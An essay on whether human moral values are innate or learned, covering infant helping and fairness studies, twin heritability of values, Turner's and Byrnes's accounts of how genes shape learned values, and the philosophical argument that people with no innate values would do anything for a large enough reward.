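Some researchers have reported much subtler judgements in infants. Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013), in *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, reported that 10-month-olds preferred a helper only when the characters knew which object the protagonist wanted. Most of this work used the same reaching measure with similarly small groups, so it needs replicating too. Woo and colleagues say that the overall preference for helpers remains robust in meta-analyses that include the failed replications. That is some evidence that infants prefer helpers in some circumstances, but combining many small studies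 can't correct for unpublished ones. For the hill scenario, the result from 567 infants deserves more weight than the result from the original 28.

### Fair shares

Research on fairness in infants usually measures surprise, judged by how long they look at an event. Marco Schmidt and Jessica Sommerville (2011) showed 15-month-olds videos of an adult sharing out food between two people, and the infants tended to look longer when one person ended up with more. Stephanie Sloane, Renée Baillargeon and David Premack (2012) found that 19-month-olds looked longer when an experimenter gave two toys to one toy giraffe and none to another than when each giraffe got one. This difference disappeared when the giraffes were inanimate, so the infants weren't just reacting to the uneven number of toys.

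Looking longer at an unequal division shows that infants didn't expect it, not that they disapproved. A toddler who has watched her parents serve hundreds of meals might expect everyone to get a plate, just as she might expect everyone to have a chair. But Hamlin cites evidence that infants in their second year also prefer characters who divide things fairly. Schmidt and Sommerville also asked the infants to share a toy with a stranger. Those who gave away the toy they liked better tended to look longer at the unequal division, while those who gave away the other toy tended to look longer at the equal one. This suggests that infants' expectations about sharing are related to their own generosity. It also means that infants don't all have the same expectations, though one might predict that they would if a rule of equal division were innate.

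### Toddlers who help

In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested whether 18-month-olds would help an adult they had just met. For example, he would drop a clothes peg and fail to reach it, or bump into the doors of a closed cupboard with his arms full of magazines. Of the 24 toddlers, 22 helped at least once, usually within ten seconds and before he had asked. He didn't thank or reward them. They were much less likely to pick up the peg when he threw it down on purpose, so they weren't just returning dropped objects as a game. At 14 months, children also hand over things an adult can't reach, but they are worse at more complicated kinds of help.

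These studies are better evidence about motives than the puppet shows, because the toddlers made a small sacrifice to do something for somebody else. Toddlers don't seem to need the offer of a reward to help, and in one later experiment, offering one reduced how much they helped afterwards.

The toddlers' motive is less clear. They may have cared about the man's problem, or they may have enjoyed joining in or disliked seeing an action left unfinished. *Infants Understand Others' Needs* tested whether infants understand need. Its 71 participants, aged 9 to 18 months, watched one character fail to get past an obstacle and another reach its goal alone. When a third character set out to help, the infants expected it to go to the one in difficulty, and age made no difference. So infants may recognise need before they regularly act on it, which makes concern a more plausible explanation of later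 helping but does not prove it.

Experience affects how much toddlers help. Rodolfo Cortes Barragan and Carol Dweck (2014) had some one- and two-year-olds play back and forth with an adult for a few minutes, while others played alongside her with their own toys. The first group was much more likely to help her afterwards. By 18 months, a child has also had many chances to learn that adults are delighted when she hands them things. We therefore can't assume that her motive for helping is unlearned, although she may not be helping to get that reaction.

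### From early to unlearned

A six-month-old who is awake for ten hours a day has had about 1,800 hours of experience, much of it with people who feed her, pick her up and bring her what she can't reach. She could easily have learned to associate helpful people with good things. Newborns don't look longer at faces of the race they see most often, but three-month-olds tend to, so some social preferences can develop through experience within three months. However, a baby has probably never seen a triangle push a disc up a hill, so a learning explanation would also have to account for how she generalizes from her parents to wooden shapes.

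Newborns offer a stricter test because they have had little time to learn about helping. In 2025, Alessandra Geraci and colleagues reported that babies about five days old looked longer at animations of helping than at animations of hindering. If other laboratories confirm the result, it will be the best evidence so far that some relevant tendency is innate. But that tendency would be to watch certain kinds of movement, which may be very different from preferring one character to another because of how it behaved. The history of the hill experiment is also a good reason to wait for replications.

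Comparing infants with different upbringings would also help, since an innate preference for helpers should appear whether the infants' parents are warm or cold. *Variability in social reasoning* describes a literature that seems to support both universal expectations about helpers and individual differences. Woo and colleagues leave open where such evaluations come from, and point out that experience would strengthen and alter even an evolved ability.

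Failed replications remove much of the evidence that the preference is present from the start. They don't show that it is learned, because an innate preference could appear later, as facial hair does.

### From liking helpers to moral motives

Even a reliable preference for helpers would not be a moral judgement. A concert audience can dislike a bad singer who has done them no harm without condemning her morally. To judge that the hinderer acted wrongly, an infant would have to think something like "it shouldn't have done that", and reaching for the helper does not show that she thinks this. The infant may only be choosing the character that looks more useful to have around.

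Infants may be judging the relationship between the characters rather than what each character is like. Powell and colleagues ask whether infants who see one character help another infer that the helper is a helpful sort of character, or only that the two have some relationship. An infant who thinks the helper is the climber's friend has learned about their relationship, but little about whether the helper is good.

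Some findings come closer to morality. Hamlin reports that toddlers who had to give a treat to a puppet tended to choose a helper, while those who had to take one away tended to choose a hinderer. This resembles reward and punishment, but the experimenter decided that a puppet should lose a treat. In the same research, 8-month-olds preferred a character who obstructed a previous hinderer to one who helped it. They may have thought that the hinderer deserved to be obstructed, although Scarf and colleagues believe that simple associations could also explain this.

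Judging other people's behaviour is also different from being motivated to behave well oneself. A baby could prefer the rabbit that returns the ball and still snatch her sister's. In the bribe example, the puppet shows might help explain why the woman would dislike a man who broke a stranger's arm, but we also need to explain why she would refuse to break it herself. The studies of toddlers' helping are more relevant to her refusal, and they support an early prosocial motive, though not necessarily an innate one.

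Arber Tasimi and Karen Wynn (2016) tested whether infants would accept food from a mean character who offered more than a nice one. Infants took the smaller offer from the nice character when the difference was modest, but switched to the mean character when it was extreme.

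## How genes could specify a value

Research on infants looks for values that children have before they could have learned them. Twin studies ask how far genes account for the differences in what people value. Even if genes make some people kinder than others, that doesn't show that kindness is innate. If it did, we would still want to know how DNA could make anybody care about a value such as honesty.

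### What twin studies measure

Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike in some trait, genes probably influence it.

Suppose researchers give many pairs of twins a questionnaire about fairness, and the scores correlate at 0.6 in identical pairs and 0.4 in fraternal pairs. Let a be the share of the variation associated with genes, and c the share associated with growing up in the same home. Identical twins have all of both in common, but fraternal twins have only half of a:

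identical twins: a + c = 0.6

fraternal twins: a/2 + c = 0.4

Subtracting the second line from the first gives a/2 = 0.2, so heritability is 0.4 and c is 0.2. The remaining 0.4 comes from measurement error and whatever makes identical twins differ, such as having separate friends.

This assumes that people treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins. If parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike, and this affects their values, the estimate will be too high. A noisy questionnaire makes the estimate too low. If half the variation in the scores is noise, the correlations fall to 0.3 and 0.2, and the estimate falls to 0.2. With 250 pairs of each kind, the margin of error would be about 0.33, so the researchers couldn't distinguish this estimate from zero. Without the noise, the estimate would be 0.4, with a margin of about 0.26.

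The main dispute about the first twin study of moral foundations is over measurement. Kevin Smith and colleagues (2017) reported "little evidence that moral foundations are heritable" and found that individuals' scores changed substantially over time. Haidt had reviewed an earlier version for a different journal in 2014. He later posted his review on the website of his book, *The Righteous Mind* (2016), adding that nothing could fix the measurement problems in the study's first wave. The scores may be unstable because people's moral concerns change from year to year, or because the questionnaire doesn't measure them well.

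*Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* (2020) still described this as the only published direct test. Zakharin and Bates (2022) then reported two twin studies with 2,020 participants in all. They tested whether the foundations are heritable, whether each is genetically distinct, and whether two broader groups of concerns, "individualising" (care and fairness) and "binding" (loyalty, authority and sanctity), are heritable. Their first study supported the predictions that the foundations and the two broader groups are heritable. This is stronger evidence for Haidt's general claim that genes influence moral outlook than for his list of five separate foundations.

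Timothy Bates has also studied utilitarian thinking in 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins from Brisbane. According to PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*, he estimated heritability at 58% for an impartial commitment to everyone's welfare and 42% for willingness to harm some people for a greater good. Both estimates are based on questionnaire answers, and someone who agrees that all lives count equally may still favour her nephew when she gives away money.

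Twin researchers have found genetic influences on kindness and callousness too. Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin (2006) analysed parents' ratings of how helpful and considerate their twins were. The genetic share of the variation rose from 0.32 at age two to 0.61 at age seven, while the share associated with the home fell from 0.47 to 0.03. Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) studied teachers' ratings of callous-unemotional traits (a lack of guilt and of concern for others) in seven-year-olds. They attributed about two thirds of the gap between very callous children and the average child to genes. Genes also explained 81% of the antisocial behaviour of callous children, compared with 30% for other badly behaved children.

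Dolan (2022), in *Nature or nurture?*, describes a study of hundreds of adolescent twins in which parenting appeared to be one of the links between psychopathy in parents and callousness in their children. This is compatible with a heritability of two thirds, which leaves a third for other influences. Estimates can also depend on who rates the twins, because parents compare their twins with each other and may exaggerate the differences between fraternal twins.

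### Heritable differences and innate values

Genes can influence a value by changing how easily someone learns it. Suppose one boy is timid and his brother is bold. The timid boy stops hitting people after one quiet scolding, while his brother ignores the first ten. If genes explain the difference in temperament, a twin study of many such children will find that obeying the rule against hitting is heritable. But the boys learned the rule from their parents. If their parents had taught them to hit back, the timid boy might have learned that sooner too.

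A low estimate wouldn't count against innateness either, as the example of five-fingered hands showed. Twin studies make it likely that genes affect how people turn out morally, but they can't show whether the genome contains anything like a value.

### Can genes refer to something the brain hasn't learned?

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that the genome can't directly specify most of the values people have. He started with a programmer who wants a machine to care about trees. The machine will learn what a tree is, but beforehand nobody can say which part of its network will hold the concept, so the programmer has nothing to attach the caring to. Turner thinks genes are in the same position with respect to a brain. Applied to honesty, his argument goes like this:

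1. People learn the concept of honesty, and each person's brain stores it in some pattern of connections between neurons.
2. Which neurons are involved depends on experience, so they differ between people.
3. An innate circuit can respond to a concept only if the genes that build the circuit can specify where to find it.
4. So no innate circuit can detect that someone is thinking about honesty and reward her for it.

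He says the same about thoughts of death, family and cheating on a partner. Signals from the senses, by contrast, enter the brain at predictable places, so genes could build a detector for cute faces out of signals from the eye and make looking at a baby rewarding.

Perhaps everyone's concept of a person forms in roughly the same part of the brain, where an innate circuit could find it. Turner objects that the brains of people blind from birth are organised very differently. A circuit wired to the usual place would miss their concept of a person, yet they care about others as sighted people do.

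The third step is the weak one. A critic replied that genes don't need to specify where in the brain a concept will be if they carry a few rough examples of what should activate it. For the concept of a tree, they could encode the equivalent of ten pictures of trees, and the innate circuit could later connect to whichever neurons respond to them most strongly. For the concept of death, they could encode something that follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves others unable to do anything. The examples only have to distinguish death from the other concepts in the brain, not define it.

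Turner accepts that this is possible in principle but thinks it very unlikely. He put the chance that genes can reach several such concepts at 3%, though his earlier estimates went as high as 8%. He thinks many of the proposed cues for death, such as illness and helplessness, are themselves learned concepts, so they would be just as hard for genes to reach. Adults also often have to explain to children that a dead person isn't asleep or far away. If the fear of death were innate, we might expect children to be afraid as soon as they understood this.

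Animals sometimes use a crude cue to identify something they must learn to recognize. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is normally its mother, though some goslings saw Konrad Lorenz first and followed him. People may identify a sibling in much the same way, by seeing their mother care for a newborn. Turner agrees that genes could, for example, store the faces a child sees most in her early years and make them rewarding, but he denies that this would amount to finding her concept of a family.

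It is hard to think of a cue that genes could use to specify honesty. Honest statements have no particular look or smell, and lies work because they sound just like honest statements. Turner's argument therefore seems much more convincing about honesty than about babies, cries of pain or familiar faces.

The argument also has less force against anyone who rejects its first step, that people learn their concepts. A supporter of universal moral grammar could say that the concepts of an agent, an intention and a cause are innate, in which case genes might encode where they are in the brain. The argument can't refute this, since it assumes the opposite.

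### Miller's objections

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope had ignored behaviour genetics. He pointed out that values are heritable and that genes influence the structure of the whole brain. Pope and Turner had assumed that the cortex, where people store most of what they know, starts out mostly random. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to inform AI safety research, replied that the cortex is random only on a small scale. Genes can determine which regions connect to which, and so what sort of pattern each region tends to learn, while experience determines the detailed connections that make up a concept.

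Miller also noted that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise as people grow up. He argued that it should fall if genes only set up a reward system and people learned the rest from experience. Byrnes expects heritability to rise even if his own account of learning is right, because people need time to find the ways of living that suit them. A girl whose innate reward function would make authoritarian ideas appealing can't adopt them until she encounters them, which may not happen until she leaves home. The rise that Knafo and Plomin found in early childhood could have a similar explanation, so it doesn't show whether Miller or Byrnes is right.

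Miller's broadest objection is that Turner's argument would also imply that genes can't build a spine. Genes can do this without detecting how a finished spine works, because genetic differences produce slightly different spines and the variants that work best spread. Pope answered that he and Turner were describing a limit on *how* genes can shape values, much as chemistry limits how a cell can work without preventing it from working. This seems right, since the location of a person's concept of honesty in her brain depends on what she has learned, unlike the position of her spine. Pope guessed that genes account for about half the variation in a typical trait, including values, so he has no reason to deny the twin results.

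But Miller has a better point, taken from Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, that evolution can leave a lot to the environment if the environment is reliable. Every child encounters solid objects, faces and other people's feelings, so genes don't have to contain information about them. If nearly every child with a certain reward function comes to dislike hurting her friends, selection can favour that reward function because of the dislike it leads to. The dislike would then be both learned and an adaptation.

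### Crude rewards and learned values

Pope, Turner and Byrnes all think that genes supply a reward function and that people learn their values from what it rewards. Byrnes estimates that describing the reward function would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. As he says, nobody thinks there are 5,000 genes for the 5,000 particular things a person likes.

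Pope and Turner call their version shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, describes human values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. For example, when someone sees a friend smile, her brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the thought of telling a joke. After enough of these events, being with a friend activates a whole set of such thoughts. On this view, valuing friendship doesn't require a gene for friendship, only a reward for something as simple as a smile, so values are more like by-products than adaptations.

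In *Shard Theory*, the pseudonymous critic ErisApprentice (2024) argues that this account resembles conditioning and some other kinds of learning psychologists have studied. But the account leaves out top-down influences, which might make values less dependent on the context in which someone learned them. For example, a person can decide at her desk that she has been unfair to her brother and treat him better the next time they meet.

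Byrnes puts more into the reward function. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain into a part that learns, including the cortex, and a part that steers, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits are innate. The steering part can detect hunger and pain but not jokes or insults, so something has to connect the learned thought that a friend is unhappy to an innate reaction. A revised preprint with the same title (2026) calls this the "symbol grounding problem". He proposes that the connection happens in several steps.

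Innate detectors respond to simple signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking, and switch on a signal that roughly means "I'm thinking about a person". Other circuits then learn which thoughts tend to accompany that signal, so that later a thought alone can switch it on. People learn to fear spiders in a similar way, and become nervous when they are merely told there is one behind them.

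The signal also briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily sensations, so if the cortex represents distress at that moment, the distress is probably the other person's. The steering part can interpret this representation because the brain has already learned what it means from one's own experiences of distress.

Finally, the steering part turns the other person's distress into a reward signal. Her distress is unpleasant if the steering part has classed her as a friend and pleasant if it has classed her as an enemy. The more important she seems, the stronger the reaction. Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of reward that this one circuit could produce.

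| How you see the other person | She isn't thinking about you | She is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: you enjoy her happiness and dislike her suffering | Approval: you enjoy being liked and admired |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: you enjoy her suffering | Provocation: you enjoy picking a fight |

He argues that approval doesn't need its own circuit, because the detectors respond most strongly when someone looks at you or speaks to you, and that person is usually thinking about you at the time. So a circuit that makes other people's pleasure rewarding will mostly teach you to want them to be pleased *with you*.

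Byrnes thinks this helps explain why people follow norms. If people you admire value honesty, being honest will make them think well of you, and even imagining their approval is pleasant. One reader objected that this doesn't explain why anyone began punishing dishonesty, since punishing a liar earns approval only where people already see it as a sign of valuing honesty. Byrnes replied that people first get angry, for purely selfish reasons, at those who make life worse for them. Once others learn that anger is a sign of what someone cares about, a person can impress an honest friend by getting angry at a liar.

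Byrnes considers the division between learning and steering very secure, but he calls the specific social circuits "oversimplified at best", and as far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that would distinguish friends from enemies. He cites an experiment in which rats freed trapped rats only if they were on friendly terms with them, but says that something simpler, such as a rewarding squeak, might explain how rats help each other. The theory is also very flexible. Some people care a lot about being admired and little about others' suffering, which is surprising if one circuit produces both concerns. Byrnes explains this by differences in when the circuit fires, but he could have explained the opposite finding just as easily.

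### Learning not to hurt a friend

Suppose a girl called Maya wants a turn on the swing, so she shoves her friend Lena off it. Lena lands hard, bursts into tears and glares at Maya.

According to shard theory, Maya's reward system responds negatively to the crying and the angry face. Her brain links this response to the thought she had just before, shoving Lena out of the way, and makes that thought less likely to recur. On other days she offers Lena a turn, Lena smiles, and the thought of taking turns becomes more likely to recur. Eventually Maya develops a shard that steers her away from rough behaviour when she is with Lena. She may still shove her little brother at home, because she learned to be gentle in a different context.

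In Byrnes's account, Maya's brainstem detects from the sight and sound of Lena that there is a person in front of her. Maya has fallen off swings herself, so her brain represents Lena's fall as painful. Because she sees Lena as a friend, that pain is unpleasant for her too, and hurting Lena comes to seem bad in itself. Lena's glare is unpleasant in another way, and from it Maya learns that she doesn't want Lena to think of her as mean. Later, just imagining Lena in tears is enough to deter Maya from hurting her.

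The accounts differ most clearly about what would happen if the girls fell out. If Byrnes is right, Maya should start to enjoy seeing Lena hurt as soon as she thinks of her as an enemy, however many times she has been rewarded for being kind to her. If shard theory is right, some of Maya's old gentleness should survive for a while, because it consists of habits of thought that new experiences weaken only gradually. Psychologists could look for this in children whose friendships have just ended, but nobody seems to have done so with these two theories in mind.

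They also suggest different reasons why Maya might still be kind at thirty. Byrnes holds that people unlearn a desire once it stops predicting reward. As a child he wasn't allowed to drive, but when he was old enough he started without a second thought. If kindness were only a childhood habit that kept her parents happy, Maya should drop it just as easily, so he concludes that something innate must keep rewarding it. Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, suggested in the same exchange that people internalise only some useful behaviours as *moral* principles, probably those they were taught to see in moral terms. For example, they learn that punching someone in the face is a moral matter but shredding a dollar isn't. That could also explain why Byrnes's habit of not driving didn't last, but it doesn't explain why teaching a rule in moral terms should make it last. Byrnes thinks it lasts because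 people have an innate drive to take pride in following norms.

If that is right, genes could help make Maya kind without containing any rule against hurting people. They could also make her kinder or less kind than others by changing the strength of the circuit. Byrnes thinks many people with psychopathic traits have weak sympathy and approval rewards. This account would fit the high heritability of callousness, but so would many other theories.

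The woman in the bribe example might refuse for both of Byrnes's reasons. Imagining the stranger's scream would be unpleasant, and so would imagining what her friends would think of her, even if they would never find out. But because this discomfort depends on what she imagines, it also gives her a reason not to imagine it. Byrnes points out that people can avoid the discomfort of sympathy by relieving someone's suffering or by looking away, and the million dollars would give her a strong incentive to think about something else.

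## The argument that people without innate values would do anything for reward

Some people would take the woman's refusal in the bribe example as evidence of innate values all by itself, without looking at infants, twins or genes. If she had got all her values from other people, they reason, then other people could also have paid her to drop them. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Only reward moves a person who has no innate values.
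2. Anyone whom only reward moves will do any act if the reward is large enough.
3. People will not do just any act for reward.
4. So people have innate values.

If the first three steps are true, the fourth follows, but only for people who would refuse. If half the population would break a stranger's arm for enough money, the argument would leave open whether that half had any innate values. It also doesn't identify which innate values the people who refuse have. The woman might have turned down the million because she was born with a dislike of hurting people, or with a squeamishness about the sound of breaking bones.

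### Rousseau, Chomsky and Yudkowsky

Jean-Jacques Rousseau, among others, came close to this argument in his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), which Chomsky discusses in *Language and Freedom* (1973). Rousseau believed that freedom is essential to human nature, and his evidence was that people give up pleasure, wealth and even their lives to keep it. But he also thought that people value freedom only while they have it, and that those who have lost it boast about how peaceful their chains are. If so, whether someone would sell her freedom depends a great deal on the life she has had, and free people's refusal to sell theirs is poor evidence that they were born valuing it.

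Chomsky was arguing against behaviourism. He wrote that if humans were "indefinitely malleable", with no innate structures of mind and no intrinsic social or cultural needs, they would be "fit subjects" for shaping by governments, corporate managers and central committees. He added that anyone with some confidence in the human species will hope that people aren't so malleable, but he admitted at the end of the essay that hopes and moral judgements can't decide whether a theory of human nature is true. He did not argue that people resist such shaping and must therefore have an innate nature, so he gives a reason to want innate values to exist but no reason to think they do.

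The phrase "fit subjects" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a central committee would find malleable people easy to shape, which is plausible, or that the committee wouldn't wrong them by shaping them, which doesn't follow. Someone who would eventually learn to accept any treatment could still be miserable until she did.

A more recent version comes from an online conversation between Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher. They discussed why children whose parents punish them for stealing mostly learn the rule "don't steal" instead of "don't get caught stealing". Alexander suggested that ordinary learning might explain it. A five-year-old who is punished for stealing a biscuit could draw either conclusion. But five-year-olds are bad at judging when they will get caught, so if he tries to follow "don't get caught", he keeps getting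 punished. He settles on "never steal" and doesn't reconsider it when he is older and cleverer.

Yudkowsky replied, in what he called his "facile answer", that the Soviets believed in this sort of psychology and tried to raise a "New Soviet Human", but got the same kind of human as before. He then cited people's skill at spotting cheats in Wason's card puzzle, which is weak evidence for anything innate, and finally the whole of experimental psychology.

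"Facile" seems fair. The Soviet experience would count against the view that values are learned only if the government had controlled what its citizens actually got rewarded for. A factory worker might hear speeches every week about selfless labour but get meat for his family by doing favours for the butcher. Any theory of learning from reward predicts that he will get good at doing such favours. The project's failure is decent evidence that a state can't produce whatever values it likes with schools, slogans and medals, but either innate values or unofficial rewards could have got in the way.

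### Whether learned values can move people by themselves

The argument assumes that learned values have no force of their own, so people act on them only while they are rewarded for it. Chomsky quotes a similar idea from Wilhelm von Humboldt, a linguist and political thinker of the late eighteenth century. Humboldt held that whatever a man does only because others have instructed him "remains alien to his true nature", and that he does it mechanically.

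The psychologist Gordon Allport took the opposite view. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he argued that a motive can outlive the need it grew from, which he called functional autonomy. For example, a young man may go to sea to earn a living and still long for the sea when he is a rich banker who no longer needs a sailor's wages. In the same way, a child who learned to be honest for praise could stay honest after the praise stops.

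A sceptic could answer that the sailor misses things that were rewarding all along, like the excitement or the company of the crew. The example shows only that a motive can survive the loss of its original reward, not the loss of every reward.

Byrnes has reason to side with the sceptic because he thinks people unlearn desires that stop predicting reward. *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (RL is reinforcement learning, or learning from reward) compares two accounts of growing up. In one, a child learns certain habits and is stuck with them. In the other, people keep adjusting as they learn what feels good, first around their parents, then around their friends, and then as adults. Byrnes prefers the second account because parents seem to have little lasting effect on adult personality, whole cultures change their minds within a few decades, and many people behave quite differently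 with their families and with their friends.

Byrnes allows for exceptions, such as regional accents and some childhood phobias. Learned prohibitions may be another, for a reason Yudkowsky mentions in passing. Someone who expects an act to turn out badly won't do it, so she never finds out that it would now turn out well. A woman who moves to a new city will soon discover whether she likes the food there, but not whether she could hurt a man for money and feel fine a week later. Learned prohibitions would therefore be more durable than learned tastes. This mechanism is plausible, though Yudkowsky said he didn't know the experimental evidence on whether people get stuck this way.

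In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism* (2003), the economist Herbert Gintis gives a fuller account of how learned values could become motives. He defines an internal norm as a pattern of behaviour that people enforce partly on themselves, through shame, guilt and loss of self-esteem. Someone who has internalised a norm of telling the truth will tell it even when doing so would otherwise leave her worse off. Like Sripada and Stich, Gintis thinks that people inherit only the capacity to internalise norms, and get the norms themselves from parents, other adults and institutions such as schools and churches.

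Gintis, drawing on Herbert Simon, explains that selection can favour the capacity to internalise norms, even though it makes people act against their own interests, because norms that harm the people who follow them "hitchhike" on useful ones. Suppose the capacity reduces people's number of offspring by 5%, because it needs extra brainpower, but lets them learn a norm of hygiene that increases it by 30%. They will then have 1.3 × 0.95 = 1.235 times as many offspring as people who can't internalise anything. If they also learn to be honest at their own expense, and this reduces their number of offspring by 3%, they will still have 1.235 × 0.97 ≈ 1.20 times as many.

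Honesty could still die out, since people who learned hygiene but not honesty would do better than people who learned both. In Gintis's model, pressure from outside the family can prevent this. Once nearly everyone is honest, honesty will last if gossip, rituals and schools convert a larger share of the remaining dishonest people in each generation than the share of offspring that people lose by being honest, which is 3% here. The model is very simple, with a single gene controlling the whole capacity, and it shows only that this could have happened. Gintis also accepts that people sometimes treat obeying norms as a strategic choice rather than following them blindly.

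If he is roughly right, the woman could have learned her objection to violence entirely from other people and still refuse the million because taking it would make her ashamed. A defender of the argument might reply that shame is innate. Perhaps it is, but someone can be capable of shame without being ashamed of violence, so the reply would show only that people have an innate capacity to acquire values, not that the values themselves are innate.

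That capacity also wouldn't protect people from Chomsky's central committee. In an earlier version of the paper, Gintis wrote that people adopt internal norms because of the authority of those who teach them, not because the norms are good for them. A government would probably prefer citizens like that to citizens who cared only about payment, since it would have to keep paying and watching the second kind.

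Turner has a different reason for doubting that only reward could motivate someone without innate values. He argues that even if reward shaped all her motives, she wouldn't necessarily end up wanting reward itself. If she enjoys going for pizza with her friends, the reward signal strengthens thoughts she had on the way, such as "it'll be fun to see everyone", but not "this will activate my reward system", because she wasn't thinking that. So she comes to want pizza and company.

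Turner asks whether a person would choose the reward without the pizza or the pizza without the reward. He concedes that most people would choose the pleasure unless they were really hungry, so he accepts that people care about pleasant experiences to some extent. But most people have heard that certain drugs are intensely pleasurable and still have no plans to try them. If maximising reward were their only aim, they would at least be tempted.

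His argument is mainly about AI systems, and he has since become less confident that it applies to language models, which are trained on a lot of text about reward before they are trained with reward. The original argument still seems good for humans, because children love their friends for years before they hear that they have a reward system.

### Whether everyone moved by reward has a price

The argument also uses "reward" in two senses. It is fairly plausible that only reward signals move people without innate values, because almost any motive might depend on those signals somehow. It is also plausible that people moved only by offered rewards, such as money, would do anything for a large enough one. But the argument needs "reward" to mean the same thing in both claims, and someone whose every motive came from her reward signals might still turn down every offer.

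Byrnes makes a similar point about parents. He accepts that children learn from reward, but thinks people often confuse this with the claim that children learn whatever their parents want to reward, which he rejects. Parents control some of a child's rewards, such as pudding and praise, but not the reward function, which is in the child's head.

Byrnes gives the example of a boy who enjoys being defiant. His parents may praise him for obedience a few times a day. Sometimes they praise him when he has misbehaved without their noticing, and sometimes the praise embarrasses him, which makes it a punishment. But if defiant thoughts feel good to him, each one is immediately rewarding, and he may have 3,000 of them a day. After years of this, he may have learned the opposite of what his parents tried to teach. The number is only an illustration, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows what innate mechanism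 could make defiance rewarding.

Somebody offering a bribe has even less control than a parent. He can decide how much money to offer, but not how the woman feels when she imagines earning it. Byrnes thinks that whether Carol takes cocaine depends on whether the thought "I'm going to do cocaine" appeals to her when it occurs to her. This is separate from whether cocaine would in fact be rewarding and from whether she expects it to be.

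Some simple mathematics shows when a person has a price. Suppose that x dollars are worth

Bx / (x + s)

to the woman, where B is the most that any amount of money could ever be worth to her, and s is the amount that would be worth half of that. The first million changes her life, the tenth changes it a bit more, and the hundredth hardly matters. Let c be the felt cost of the act, meaning how bad it would be for her to do it and to live with having done it. She will accept if Bx / (x + s) is greater than c. If c is less than B, this means that she will accept any offer above

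x = cs / (B − c)

and if c is equal to B or greater, no offer will be enough.

For example, let B be 50 and let s be 1,000, counting money in thousands of dollars, so that a million dollars is worth 25 to her. If the felt cost of breaking the stranger's arm is 40, she will turn down the million, but she does have a price, which is 40 × 1,000 / 10 = 4,000, or $4 million. If the felt cost is 60, she has no price, because no amount of money is worth as much as 50 to her.

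| Felt cost of the act (c) | Price, in thousands of dollars | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 667 | $667,000 |
| 40 | 4,000 | $4 million |
| 49 | 49,000 | $49 million |
| 60 | None | None |

The formula does not depend on where c came from. One woman might have an innate horror of hurting people, while another grew up among pacifists and learned to feel the same horror. If c is 60 for both, they will refuse the same offers. Even if the second woman learned all her values from reward, she would still be a counterexample to the claim that people like her will do anything for enough reward.

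A defender of the argument could object to the ceiling on what money is worth. Perhaps each extra million is worth less than the one before, but the total rises without limit. For instance, x thousand dollars might be worth 10 × ln(1 + x/1,000). Then even the woman with a felt cost of 60 has a price of about $402 million.

However, this doesn't rescue the argument, because the same amount of money would overcome an *innate* aversion of strength 60. If money has no ceiling, enough of it would overcome any finite aversion, innate or learned, and it is no longer true that there are things people won't do for any reward. If money does have a ceiling, people whose values are all learned can refuse every offer. The argument would work only if innate aversions could be infinitely strong and learned ones never could. It is hard to see why that would be so, since people have died for religions they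 converted to as adults.

The value of money to someone also depends on what else she cares about. A selfish woman may run out of things to buy after $20 million, whereas a woman who wants to build hospitals could use $10 billion. The generous woman has a larger B in the formula, so she might break an arm for enough money when the selfish one wouldn't do it for any amount. So being willing to do it for money isn't always a sign of weaker moral motives, and it certainly isn't a sign of having no innate ones.

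### Whether people would refuse

Researchers can partly test whether people refuse offers by making them offers, but philosophers argued about the question long before these experiments. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of a shepherd, usually known as Gyges, who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible. He uses it to seduce the queen, murder the king and take over the kingdom. Glaucon argues that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, both would behave like the shepherd, because people are just only when they can't get away with being unjust. He doesn't claim to believe this himself, and he makes the argument because he wants Socrates to refute it.

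The ring offers nearly everything a payment could buy, with no risk of punishment. If Glaucon's claim is true, the woman refuses the million only because she doesn't trust the promise that nobody will find out.

Glaucon's claim is compatible with people having innate motives, though. He says that every creature naturally wants more than its share and that law forces people to respect equality. On this view, people accept bribes because they are born greedy and refuse them because they have learned restraint, which is the reverse of what the argument from reward assumes. So even if we knew that someone would turn down every offer, we would still need to find out whether her motive for refusing was innate or learned.

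Socrates eventually answers that a person who governs his appetites by reason is better off than one ruled by them, and so would not want to live as the shepherd does. Whether or not he is right, neither he nor Glaucon has evidence about what people would do with the ring, and our guesses about what we would do are probably too flattering.

Alexander thinks that a sociopath with absolute power would probably steal all the time, but that ethics would restrain "at least a few people" in the same position. Yudkowsky suspects that humans do have an imperfect version of the rule "unless I get caught", since children test what they can get away with. He wonders whether a child who never suffers consequences for bad behaviour might grow up to act like a spoiled aristocrat, though he says he is no expert on child development. If only a few people would refrain from abusing such power, the argument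 could establish innate values in only those few.

People also do terrible things for much less than a kingdom. Stuart Armstrong, who studies the risks of AI, points out in *General purpose intelligence* that some people would do almost anything with a gun to their head. They ultimately want to avoid being shot, and for the moment the best way to do that is to obey the gunman in every detail. Jobs can have a similar effect. To earn money for the things they care about, people have organised the logistics of genocides, designed weapons and written long press releases they didn't agree with. Armstrong's purpose is to show that an AI system could have almost any goal, so he offers these as familiar observations, not as data on how many people would comply.

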